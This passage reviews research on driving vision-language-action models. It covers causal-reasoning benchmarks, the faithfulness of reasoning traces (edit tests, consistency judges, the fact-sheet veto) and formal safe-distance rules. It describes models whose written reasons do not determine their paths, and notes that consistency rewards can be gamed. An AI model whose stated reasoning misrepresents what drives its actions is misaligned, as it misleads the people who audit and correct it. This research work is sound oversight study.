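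When a red light and a pedestrian each require a car to stop, a trace that says "I am stopping for the pedestrian" names a sufficient cause. A grader who relied on removing one element at a time would wrongly reject it, because the car would still have to stop for the light if the pedestrian were removed. But the explanation is dangerously incomplete, because a model that had noticed only the pedestrian would drive through the red light once the person reached the kerb. Removing elements in combination would reveal both causes, but a scene with ten elements has 1,024 combinations.

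### Building CausalDriveBench

The benchmark starts from nuScenes, a public set of 850 driving recordings, each 20 seconds long, from Boston and Singapore. Chembu and colleagues took up to four moments from each recording and kept 3,189 in total. For each moment, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects. The model received images from four cameras, overhead maps and the measured positions and speeds of other road users, and it followed ten decision trees to label each element.

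People then reviewed every graph and corrected 46% of them. About 90% of the corrections changed a causal label, most often from cause to distractor, which happened 1,739 times. Reviewers changed a distractor to a cause only 314 times. So even a strong model given measured positions labeled too many elements as causes, although the researchers note that imperfect instructions may be partly responsible.

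From the corrected graphs, the researchers selected 815 varied moments, and a language model wrote 7,285 questions about them. Of these, 47% concern distractors, 33% active elements and 20% dormant ones. Five in six are yes-or-no questions and the rest have four options, which is why guessing scores 45.8%:

$$0.833\times\tfrac{1}{2}+0.167\times\tfrac{1}{4}\approx 0.458$$

As a final check, an annotator answered 365 of the questions without seeing the key and disagreed with it three times, an error rate of 0.8%. That is surprisingly low, given how often people disagree about what is dormant. The questions are probably easier to answer than the labels are to assign. Two people might disagree about whether a pedestrian was about to step onto the crosswalk, but it would be obvious to both whether a driver would brake if the pedestrian did.

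The benchmark also includes 1,000 target trajectories for scenes that never happened, such as the one with the drifting truck. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out where the altered objects would be and then placed the car's future positions one at a time, while a program rejected any position that caused a collision, left the lane or required too sudden a change of speed. A later audit removed 177 of 1,177 candidates for collisions or leaving the road. Of the rest, 209 belong to intervention questions and 791 to counterfactual ones.

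### What the 13 models scored

Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving VLAs and three general VLMs, most with around 8 billion parameters. The table's last two columns give ADE in metres for the scene as recorded and for a scene with a described change (the intervention targets).

| Model | All questions | Active | Distractor | ADE, recorded | ADE, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general) | 70.6% | 69% | 72% | 1.79 | 3.46 |
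| ImpromptuVLA-7B | 69.3% | 69% | 72% | 1.27 | 5.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general) | 66.0% | 57% | 73% | 3.68 | 5.76 |
| OpenREAD | 63.8% | 70% | 61% | 3.97 | 4.34 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B (general) | 62.9% | 65% | 64% | 7.71 | 4.81 |
| Orion | 57.3% | 30% | 78% | 8.10 | 7.88 |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 66% | 48% | 0.68 | 2.90 |
| RecogDrive | 54.3% | 70% | 46% | 1.19 | 4.30 |
| SafeAuto | 49.4% | 57% | 48% | 5.43 | 4.53 |
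| WiseAD | 39.4% | 51% | 35% | 2.91 | 1.97 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 46% | 33% | 1.31 | 2.70 |
| SimLingo | 34.0% | 45% | 26% | 4.65 | 5.07 |
| OmniDrive | 24.1% | 31% | 21% | 5.39 | 4.51 |

A model that guessed at random in the right format would score about 46%. The best model scores about 25 points above that, and four models score below it, which ignorance alone doesn't explain. Their low scores are partly due to formatting, because the scoring program marks any answer it cannot read as wrong. Orion got every question of several multiple-choice types wrong, apparently for this reason, but it ranks fourth on yes-or-no questions, with 68.7%.

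Some of the differences between models' scores may come from a habit of answering "yes" or "no" regardless of the scene. In some questions, a striking distractor is offered as the reason for the car's behaviour, and the right answer is normally "no". Orion gets 94% of these right and Alpamayo 1.5 gets 17%. Other questions involve two independent causes, where learning that one is present makes the other less necessary as an explanation. On these, Orion gets 12% and Alpamayo gets 66%. Chembu and colleagues attribute high scores on this second type to a habit of answering "no", but that habit would also have helped Alpamayo with the distractors, so it can't be the whole explanation. The benchmark contains some pairs of nearly identically worded questions, one about a real cause and one about a distractor. Giving credit only when a model gets both right would expose either habit, as paired scoring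 did in the spatial tests.

Two other AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, graded the written reasoning from 0 to 2. Every tested model did worst on conditionality, recognising that one thing matters only if another holds. The average score for conditionality was 0.54, compared with 1.16 for whether the reasoning agreed with the model's own answer. Orion's reasoning scored 0.19 overall, so it gave very little support for the answers Orion got right.

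Training a model to drive seems to make it worse at these questions. Compared with general VLMs that share their language models, OpenREAD scored lower by 2.3 points, RecogDrive by 8.7, UniDrive-VLA by 11.2 and Alpamayo 1.5 by 33.7. Chembu and colleagues suspect that Alpamayo lost so much because its training rewarded agreement between reasoning and path, which may tie the reasoning to familiar manoeuvres. They base this on three models and did not retrain any of them with a different reward. The pairs are also not perfectly matched, since RecogDrive was built from InternVL3 but is compared with InternVL-3.5. Losing all causal knowledge would take a model from 70.6% down to chance, a drop of 24.8 points. At least 8.9 of Alpamayo's 33.7 points must therefore come from something else, such as unreadable answers or a tendency to treat every visible object as a cause.

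### Answers and trajectories

Across the 13 models, the correlation between accuracy on the questions and error on the recorded path is −0.1, where −1 would mean that better answers always came with smaller errors. UniDrive-VLA has the most accurate paths but ranks seventh on the questions. These results are good evidence that neither score can replace the other, but weaker evidence that the two abilities are unrelated. With only 13 models, the usual 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to +0.5, so this comparison could miss a fairly strong link, especially when formatting failures add noise to one of the scores.

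The changed scenes seem to offer a more direct test. If a model treats a pedestrian stepping out as a reason to brake, its trajectory should change when that event is added to its input. Most models did poorly. Orion produced nearly the same path in 98.7% of cases and RecogDrive in 89%, while others changed their paths far too much. WiseAD did best by a wide margin, adjusting in the right direction and by a sensible amount about half the time, although it scored below chance on the questions.

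However, the researchers changed only the text. The cameras still showed the original scene, with no pedestrian in the road, so a model that ignored the description was trusting its cameras over a sentence, which is often what we want from a car. (Whether a model's own trace steers its path is the subject of the next section.)

The target paths also cannot include braking harder than 3 metres per second squared, because the program that checked them allowed the speed to change by at most 1.5 metres per second every half second. If a pedestrian steps out in front of a car travelling at 10 metres per second, the target path might brake at this limit while a model brakes twice as hard. Over the three seconds scored, the model's ADE would be 4.4 metres, about the same as the average error of the 13 models (4.46 metres), even though it made the better emergency stop. These errors are therefore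 hard to interpret without also looking at the paths.

The tested models are small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of what the largest models could do. The definitions and question types will probably remain useful longer than the ranking.

### Explanations written with the future in view

Many verifiers use reference-based scoring instead of causal graphs. They compare a model's trace with a reference explanation, a short written account of why the recorded driver acted as they did. The scoring can only be as good as the references. Developers need thousands of them, both for scoring and for training sets such as NVIDIA's Chain of Causation data for Alpamayo-R1, so a large "teacher" model usually writes at least the first draft. The teacher receives the camera frames, the car's speed, the route and, very often, the path the driver went on to take. Including the path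 keeps the explanation consistent with the recorded action. Without it, the teacher might produce a justification for braking in a scene where the driver carried on.

In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how showing the teacher model the recorded future affects its explanations. They had the same teacher, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, explain each of 100 difficult scenes with hard braking, stops or sharp turns twice. The two prompts were identical except that one included ten positions from the recorded future. Neither asked the teacher to justify a known action. Two people rated the explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them.

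| | Path hidden | Path shown |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with a severe hallucination | 29% | 50% |
| Preferred in direct comparison (15.5% were ties) | 60.5% | 24% |

A severe hallucination is an invented object, event or traffic control that affects the decision. In one case, the teacher was shown a path that turned, and its explanation cited a mandatory-turn sign that did not exist. Explanations written with the path in view also scored lower on whether the conclusion followed from the evidence, because the teacher had worked backward from the outcome. If those explanations become the references, a verifier will penalize a model for not mentioning the nonexistent sign.

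The result comes from one teacher, with its extended reasoning switched off, and from scenes chosen because the driver did something that constant speed and direction would not predict. The effect is probably smaller on a straight road, where the path reveals little. The raters did not see the future either, so if a path led the teacher to infer something real but barely visible, they might have marked it as invented. Such an explanation would still be a poor reference for a model that has to decide from the same frames. Even with the path hidden, 29% of the explanations contained a severe hallucination.

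A similar bias appears when models choose between paths. Huang and colleagues gave models six possible trajectories, one of them close to the recorded path. When Qwen3-VL-8B saw the options from the start, it chose that path 28.1% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. When it had to commit to a decision from the scene before seeing the options, it chose it 56.6% of the time. Training it with a reward for correct choices raised this to 76.4%, but its causal reasoning score from an AI judge hardly changed, rising from 0.431 to 0.442 out of 1. Adding a checklist of relevant evidence for each scene to the reward raised the reasoning score to 0.658. For Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller but newer model, rewarding the choice alone produced most of the improvement.

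The finding also raises the question of whether CausalDriveBench's reviewers, who corrected graphs drafted by a machine, accepted causes they would not have named themselves. They changed nearly half of the graphs, so they weren't simply approving them. Comparing the final graphs with ones that people drew from scratch would help show whether the drafts influenced the reviewers.

### Causal tests outside driving

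Larger models show a similar weakness on general video tests. *CaST-Bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,066 questions about 1,015 everyday videos, such as why a woman stopped walking (a child had bent down). The model has to choose one of six answers and mark when and where the evidence appears. People got 91.9% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.3% and GPT-5 46.3%. Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 23.1%, so the questions are much harder to guess than many of the spatial ones.

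Only 7.6% of Gemini's responses and 12.7% of GPT-5's combined a correct answer with well-located evidence. The benchmark labels a correct answer "spurious" if none of the marked evidence is accurate enough. That label is too strong, because the spatial tests found that models are bad at drawing boxes, and a model may have detected the child but drawn the box in the wrong place.

The researchers also applied a kind of removal test to their own questions, blanking out the evidence in the video and discarding any question that a model could still answer. Together with a text-only filter and human review, this left 40% of the original questions. The removal test shows that the evidence is needed to answer the question, not that it caused the event. For example, hiding the moment when the woman stops would also make the question unanswerable, even though her stopping is the effect.

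Simulated scenes avoid this difficulty because someone can remove the object and run the scene again. One example is CLEVRER, an older set of five-second animations of colliding objects. *PhysMind* (2026) explains that CLEVRER's counterfactual questions are about what would happen if a named object were removed, and that deleting that object's collisions from the original sequence is not enough to answer them, because the other objects may then hit each other. The answers are exact, but the scenes contain only a few simple shapes on a plain surface.

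There is less evidence for robots. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) describes most instruction-following robots as reactive, choosing each action based on what they currently see, and lists counterfactual reasoning as future work. The instruction also complicates the removal test. In "turn left after the bookcase", the bookcase is neither an obstacle nor a hazard, but moving it would change where the robot turns.

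*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest robot test. It puts 4,968 questions about 60 crowded scenes to VLMs, including whether and how a pedestrian and the robot are affecting each other's movement. At least five people answered the questions for each scene, and a model's score is the share of them who gave the same answer as the model. If three of five people say that a pedestrian is yielding to the robot and two say that the pedestrian is not reacting to it, "yielding" scores 0.6 and "not reacting" scores 0.4. A second score divides each share by the share of the most popular answer, so these become 1 and 0.67, which reduces the penalty where people disagree.

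The tested models included Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and the best of them scored below both a simple rule-based program and the most common human answer. Such scores measure whether a model identifies the same causes as people do. If a pedestrian stops to read a message and most onlookers think the pedestrian is giving way to the robot, a model that gives the same wrong answer scores higher than one that gives the right answer.

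## Faithfulness: whether the stated reason determines the movement

A model can name a real cause in the scene and still move for another reason, like the car in the earlier example that brakes before every crosswalk. Comparing the model's trace with the scene can't reveal the problem, because the trace describes the scene correctly.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the action. Correctness is a separate property again, and a trace can have any one of the three without the other two:

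| What the model does | Correct | Improves driving | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at every crosswalk and accurately describes the pedestrian at this one | Yes | No | No |
| Avoids pedestrians better after training on explanations, but puts them on the wrong side in its text and draws its path from the images | No | Yes | No |
| Brakes because it has written about a pedestrian who does not exist | No | No | Yes |

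Foutter and colleagues also examined whether better driving comes with better text. They compared versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning, using 200 scenes. An annotator judged whether each version's text fitted the image, and the researchers recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's. The later version's sideways error improved most reliably where its text was also better. But its paths often improved when neither text fitted the scene, and sometimes when the earlier version had the better text.

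### An intervention and a consistency check

The strict definition of faithfulness is interventional. If someone changes the stated reason and leaves everything else alone, the path must change accordingly. Foutter and colleagues formalise this by treating the trace as a chain, in which the model turns its observation *o* into a description of the scene, then a justification, then a manoeuvre, and finally the path *a*:

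$$o\rightarrow z_1\rightarrow z_2\rightarrow z_3\rightarrow a$$

The model is faithful if overwriting any step affects the path only through the steps that follow it. For the justification and any replacement text $z_2'$, this means

$$P\big(a\mid o,\,z_1,\,do(z_2=z_2')\big)=\sum_{z_3}P(z_3\mid z_2')\,P(a\mid z_3)$$

On the left, someone overwrites the justification but leaves the images and the description unchanged. On the right, the model chooses a manoeuvre based on the new justification, and the path depends only on that manoeuvre. If someone changes the manoeuvre from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, even if everything in the images suggests driving straight on.

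Taken literally, this requirement is too strict for any competent driver to meet. The last step is a short phrase such as "yield, keep lane", which doesn't give the distance to the crosswalk, so a model must also use the images while it draws the path to stop in the right place. Experiments therefore test a looser requirement, that the path shifts to match the new text.

Interventions are slow and hard to use in training, so Foutter and colleagues propose a weaker test that needs only the model's ordinary output. A trace is consistent only if all five of these pairs agree: the images and the description, the description and the justification, the justification and the manoeuvre, the manoeuvre and the path, and the justification and the path.

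A faithful model will pass this test. If each step really came from the one before, the two should agree, and so should the justification and the path, which are linked through the manoeuvre. (The proof also needs the model to use words in their ordinary sense. A model that turned right whenever it wrote "left" would depend entirely on its text and would still fail.)

Consistency does not imply faithfulness. Suppose a model has two separate parts that both receive the images, one generating the sentence and the other the path. At the crosswalk, the sentence says the car will slow down for the pedestrian and the path shows it braking, so all five pairs agree. But if we replace the sentence with "the road is clear", the path stays the same. In Pearl's terms, consistency is an association between text and path, while faithfulness is a claim about how the path would change if we intervened on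 the text.

### Training with and without reasoning

In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (October 2025), Song, Huai and colleagues tested whether a driving model needs its reasoning at all. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a public collection of real driving. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning after being given the path the driver went on to take. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on versions of the data with different parts missing. "Vehicle state" means the car's current motion, recent positions and navigation goal, all given as text. The scores are out of 100 and cover three seconds of driving.

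| Training data | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, vehicle state and reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 | 0.33 m |
| Images and vehicle state | 92.6 | 92.6 | 0.33 m |
| Vehicle state only | 92.9 | 92.5 | 0.32 m |
| Images and reasoning | 54.6 | 79.2 | 2.26 m |

Removing the reasoning, alone or together with the cameras, made no difference, but removing the vehicle state made planning far worse. Song and colleagues conclude that the models extrapolate from their recent motion, and that the reasoning is a by-product of training that does not influence the plan.

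The table supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. If a model without cameras does as well as one with them, the test rewards extrapolation so heavily that even excellent reasoning would add little. The comparison also measures whether reasoning improves performance, and a model could follow its text closely without performing any better.

Song and colleagues ran one direct test of faithfulness. In the model trained on everything, they replaced the decision in its text with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model finish. Its score fell only from 92.6 to 92.4 in open loop and from 92.4 to 92.2 in closed loop. A model that followed the new decisions would have driven wrongly and lost many more points.

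False vehicle state had a much larger effect. The researchers added a false sideways velocity, equal to a tenth of the car's speed, to the input of a version trained further with reinforcement learning. The end of the planned path moved by 5.9 metres on average, about twice as far as the false velocity alone would have carried the car. When they mirrored the sideways movement in the car's recent path, the model reversed its manoeuvre, but its text still gave reasons for the original direction in every sample they inspected.

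Song and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that set how much each earlier part of the input contributes to the next output. While the model produced the path, its final layer gave 27% of its attention to the vehicle state, 19% to the reasoning and under 2% to the images. They count this as further evidence of a disconnect, but the 19% given to the reasoning is not negligible, and attention doesn't show what the model did with the information.

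### Editing the traces of four models

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, an October 2026 paper from KAIST, a South Korean university, reports the most systematic set of edits so far. The researchers tested four published driving models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. Without changing the models, they edited the text that each had written for a scene and had the model produce a new path from the edited text.

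A path can shift because the wording changed, even if the meaning did not. The researchers therefore also gave each model a paraphrase of its own text and subtracted the shift that this caused. With *d* as the ADE between the new path and the path from the original text,

$$\text{effect of an edit}=d(\text{edited text})-d(\text{paraphrase})$$

For example, if an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is 0.6 metres. To judge whether an effect was large, the researchers divided it by the shift they got from blanking the cameras.

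The table gives the average effects in metres. A language model writes the "rewritten" decisions to contradict the originals, such as "nudge right" in place of "nudge left", and a fixed template produces the "negated" decisions. The ORION results come from a different set of scenes.

| | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision from another scene | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Cameras blanked |
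|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

Removing the text from AutoVLA and ORION affected them more than most changes to its meaning did. Deleting AutoVLA's text moved its path 26% as far as blanking the camera did, but this may only show that a model trained with text in that position behaves oddly when the text is missing. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase did.

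Alpamayo 1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of content. Rewriting its decision had the largest effect of any such change, moving the path 0.64 metres, or 19.46% of the effect of blanking its cameras. Deleting its text moved the path no further than paraphrasing it did. Apparently the model can plan from the images without its text, but a contradictory sentence can still shift the path somewhat.

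The KAIST researchers interpret these numbers as weak coupling. But the comparison with blanked cameras may make the effects look too small, because a sentence wouldn't be expected to matter as much as the model's entire view of the road. It would be better to compare the effects with the change that the new text called for. "Nudge left" and "nudge right" might describe paths only a metre or two apart, and the rewritten decisions moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by 2.1 metres. However, ADE doesn't measure direction. A path that moved 0.64 metres the wrong way would count as much as one that followed the new instruction, so we can't tell from these averages whether the path changed as the text specified.

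The researchers also compared the stated direction with the path in the models' unedited output, using the method described earlier. AutoVLA's path ended on the side stated in its text in 187 of 202 scenes (93%). Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155 (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), both close to chance.

The two tests therefore rank the models in opposite orders. AutoVLA's words match its path, but changing the words hardly affects the path. Alpamayo 1.5's path responds to changes in its words but does not reliably match them. AutoVLA is close to the two-part model described above. It also receives a driving instruction, so if it is told to turn left, it could write about turning left and steer left without either depending on the other.

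The result for Alpamayo 1.5 may be partly due to the measure. Its traces often describe small manoeuvres, such as moving over slightly for a stopped truck. On a left-hand bend, a car that moves slightly right within its lane still ends up to the left of its starting direction. Yu and colleagues had people compare text and path for the same model, and 74 of the 100 traces they had accepted matched the path. That count also covers braking, so the figures are not directly comparable, but it suggests that 46% understates how well the model's text describes its movement.

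In a final test, the KAIST researchers took the object given as the reason in a model's trace, erased it from every camera frame along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They did this for 425 objects across three models. The new traces never cited the erased object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the scene. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one example, erasing a stopped truck on the left changed Alpamayo 1.5's trace from nudging right because of the truck to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed nearly the same. The researchers give examples of such failures but do not count them.

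### Conflicting results for Alpamayo 1.5

Chembu and colleagues ran a much smaller test of the same kind for CausalDriveBench, using a single scene. They replaced the text of Alpamayo 1.5 with explanations that called for incompatible manoeuvres. The path stayed the same every time, whichever parts of the input they hid.

The results conflict less than they appear to. Chembu and colleagues tested one scene, which can prove that a model sometimes ignores its text, and they claim no more than that. The KAIST figure of 0.64 metres is an average, so every path may have moved by 0.64 metres, or a fifth of them may have moved by 3.2 metres and the rest not at all. The replacement text in the single-scene test may also never have reached the component that draws the path. The KAIST researchers guarded against this kind of problem by first feeding each model its own text through the same procedure.

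It is somewhat unclear which model each group tested. The KAIST researchers say that Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 have the same design, but that R1 learned only from examples while 1.5 also went through reinforcement learning. But the method in *Alpamayo-R1* includes reinforcement learning, so their description can hold only for the particular weights they downloaded. Chembu and colleagues label their model Alpamayo 1.5 but cite the Alpamayo-R1 paper for it, perhaps just as a convenient reference for the design. If they did run R1, the disagreement nearly disappears, because R1's path moved by only 0.07 metres when the KAIST researchers gave it a decision from another scene.

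If the KAIST description of the weights is right, reinforcement learning may have made the path more sensitive to the text. But this compares only two models, and NVIDIA may have changed other things between them. The trend also didn't continue in a later model, Alpamayo 2. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of how driving models react to hazards, found that fixed replacement text had a smaller effect on Alpamayo 2 than on Alpamayo 1.5. When a follow-up experiment blocked the path-drawing component from attending to any of the generated text, Alpamayo 2's path moved 0.33 metres (38%) less than Alpamayo 1.5's. This implies shifts of roughly 0.5 metres for Alpamayo 2 and 0.9 metres for Alpamayo 1.5. Like deletion, blocking shows that a model uses something in the text, but not that it uses the meaning.

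### Training a model to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues built Pinocchio, a judge that checks the five pairs in their consistency test. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro label a large set of traces and trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a much smaller model, to reproduce the labels. On a sample that people also labelled, Gemini agreed with the human majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. The smaller model's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent examples, ranged from 78% to 94%.

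They then used Pinocchio in reinforcement learning. They rewarded the policy for a low ADE, a high probability, as estimated by the judge, that each pair was consistent, and the correct format. They compared this policy with others trained on different rewards. The comparison used about 20,000 scenes from Germany, whereas all the training scenes came from the United States.

| Main reward | ADE | All five pairs consistent | Description fits images | Path fits justification |
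|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Low ADE | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Agreement with an expert's reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio and low ADE | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent traces, 18 percentage points ahead of training on ADE alone and 4 ahead of the reward for agreeing with an expert, but its ADE was about 4% higher than with ADE training alone. It did worst at matching descriptions to images, which was also one of the hardest pairs for the judge. Gemini supplied the judge's labels and graded the final results, so some of the gain may come from learning what Gemini accepts.

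To test rarer situations, Foutter and colleagues had Gemini paint hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, into 66 scenes. The Pinocchio policy's reason and path both responded properly to the hazard in 7.6% of scenes, against 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is only about five scenes against three, though the researchers describe it as a 1.6-fold improvement. The difference in the paths alone is more convincing, since Pinocchio's path was suitable in 31.8% of scenes and Alpamayo's in 15.4%.

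All these gains are in consistency or in the response to changed images, and Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could pass every check while computing its path without using the text. A reward for agreement between words and path can encourage this, as a later section explains. The missing experiment is to edit the Pinocchio policy's traces, as the KAIST researchers did for other models, and measure whether its path moves more than before.

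### Taking the reasons from a planner's own record

Another approach is to start with reasons that are known to be faithful. A traditional rule-based planner selects its path by explicit calculation, so its internal record gives the real reasons for that path. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recorded three such planners in simulated versions of 520 nuPlan scenarios. One of them generates several candidate paths, discards those that break a safety rule, scores the rest and picks the best. A program turned each record into text with four parts (the scene, the active constraint, the candidates and the decision), and the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B to write this text and then the path.

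With three cameras, adding the detailed text lowered the ADE over three seconds from 0.47 to 0.26 metres, and the share of paths that missed by more than a set threshold from 8.3% to 6.4%. With eight cameras, the ADE fell from 0.54 to 0.26 metres. A shorter version that gave the decisions without the steps behind them produced nearly all of the improvement.

This reasoning is clearly functional, unlike the reasoning in DriveMind. This is probably because a rule-based planner's path follows directly from a few quantities, such as the gap to the car ahead, and the text states them. GPT-4.1 wrote its explanations of human driving after the event, and they may have contained little that would help predict the path.

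Gao and colleagues argue that their reasoning is tied to the action by construction. This is true of the planner, which produces its record and path in one calculation. But the trained model only imitates the record and path, and nothing in its training prevents it from learning each separately from the images. Its paths could improve whether or not the stated reasoning determines them, so this model also needs an edit test.

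*XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, simplifies the text further. Its model writes two to six labels from a fixed vocabulary, such as "decelerate" or "hold at the red light", then draws the path. In lane-change scenes, the average sideways error at the end of a six-second path was 1.62 metres without reasoning, 0.77 with ordinary written reasoning and 0.65 with the labels. Compared with no reasoning, written reasoning slightly increased the sideways error in general driving, while the labels reduced it.

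These results again concern performance, but a fixed vocabulary would make faithfulness much easier to test. A tester who replaces "change lane left" with "change lane right" knows what the new path should look like and doesn't have to control for paraphrasing.

### Letting stated facts veto a path

*Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) puts the reasoning outside the policy, where its influence is visible. It uses an existing planner, Drive-JEPA, without changing it. The planner proposes 32 paths and picks the one it scores highest. A separate VLM fills in a fact sheet about the scene, with items such as the colour of the traffic light, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the free distance before the car has to stop. A program then removes every path that contradicts the sheet, such as one that crosses the stop line at a red light, and the planner picks the highest-scoring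 path that remains. If no paths remain, the system keeps the planner's original choice.

This check is faithful by design, in the sense that whenever it changes the path, we know which stated fact caused the change. This does not show that the facts improve the driving, because any change to the planner's first choice might help. Jain and colleagues therefore built a matched control that switched to the planner's next-best path in the same frames without using any facts. The scores are out of 100 on a set of difficult scenes and combine checks for collisions and traffic violations with measures of progress and comfort.

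| Facts used in the check | Score | Advantage over the matched control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | |
| Facts from the VLM | 43.6 | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) |
| Exact facts from maps and annotations | 45.6 | 3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |

Exact facts clearly helped, but with the VLM's facts, the improvement over the control could still be chance. The VLM missed about a third of the red lights in real images. When the check changed a path, the stated fact was the real reason for the change, but the simulator confirmed that fact only 40% of the time. Further training made the VLM more accurate, but the gain over using no check fell from 2.4 points to 1.2.

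Jain and colleagues also gave the same facts to two learned components and let each decide how to use them. One changed its choice in more than a third of frames when the facts were removed, so it was using them. But neither component scored higher with the facts than without them, so facts can influence a component's choices without improving its driving.

The check covers less than a reasoning trace. It explains why the planner rejected some paths, but not why it chose one of the remaining paths over the others. A hazard that the VLM misses, or that has no entry on the fact sheet, produces no change and so no explanation.

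### Whether unfaithful traces are still useful

A developer could reasonably argue that most uses don't require faithfulness. Writing explanations during training can improve the paths, as Gao and colleagues found, even if the finished model does not use the explanations. The traces also give information about what the model perceives. In the KAIST experiment, the text stopped mentioning an object once the object was gone, so if a trace leaves out a visible cyclist, the model may not have detected the cyclist.

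Some independence between text and path may even make a car safer. If a model wrongly writes that the road is clear, we want it to still brake for a pedestrian visible to its cameras. Independence also helps a monitor that compares the text with the path, like the one Yu and colleagues built. If the text fully determined the path, a mistake in the text would carry over to the path, so the monitor would find no mismatch.

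People read a trace as an explanation of what the car did, so investigators who relied on an unfaithful trace after a collision could correct the wrong fault. The trace may also fail to warn of a dangerous action. Jain and colleagues cite work in which small changes to the images altered Alpamayo-R1's actions, sometimes causing a collision, while its written reasoning stayed the same.

The benefits the developer lists do not depend on treating the trace as an explanation. A model's trace can be a training aid, a rough report of what the model detects or a second opinion on its path, and each use can be tested by its results. Using the trace to explain why a car braked requires evidence that changing the trace would have changed the braking. For the driving models tested so far, that evidence is weak or mixed.

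## Safe decisions in driving: fixed rules and judgement in context

A car can drive dangerously even when its reasoning trace describes the scene correctly, names the real cause and determines the path. To check the decision itself, we need a better definition of a safe decision than one that doesn't lead to a crash.

Suppose a car is travelling at 13 metres per second (47 km/h) where the limit is 50 km/h. A parked van hides the pavement beside a crosswalk, so the car cannot detect anyone stepping out until it is 12 metres away. It drives past without slowing and nobody is there. If someone had stepped out, a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared would have needed this distance to stop:

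$$13\times 0.5+\frac{13^2}{2\times 8}\approx 17\text{ m}$$

It would have hit the person at about 32 km/h. At 10 metres per second, it would have stopped in just over 11 metres.

A decision is safety-aware if it leaves the car able to avoid causing harm whatever other people might reasonably do next, judged by what the car could know at the time. Driving past the van at 47 km/h fails this test, even though the outcome was good. If someone steps out on one pass in 500, the same decision will look safe on the other 499.

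The car also kept to the speed limit, so a check for speeding would not flag it. Many traffic codes also require drivers to choose a speed suited to the visibility, but that rule is much harder to turn into a program. Comparison with a human driver may not help either, because the fast path scores better on ADE if the recorded driver also passed the van at 47 km/h.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

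In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of rules for judging driving decisions by what could have happened. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It requires a car never to cause a crash, as long as other road users stay within stated limits. It does not require the car to rule out every crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot do that.

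The simplest rule sets how far a car must stay behind the one in front. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, at $b_{\max}$. From speed $v_f$, it stops after

$$\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

The rear car, at speed $v_r$, needs a time $\rho$ to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating at $a$ during that time. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. Its total distance is

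$$v_r\rho+\frac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}$$

The rear car brakes less hard than the front car, so once it is the faster of the two, it stays faster and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the minimum safe distance is the difference between the two stopping distances:

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\frac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

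The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

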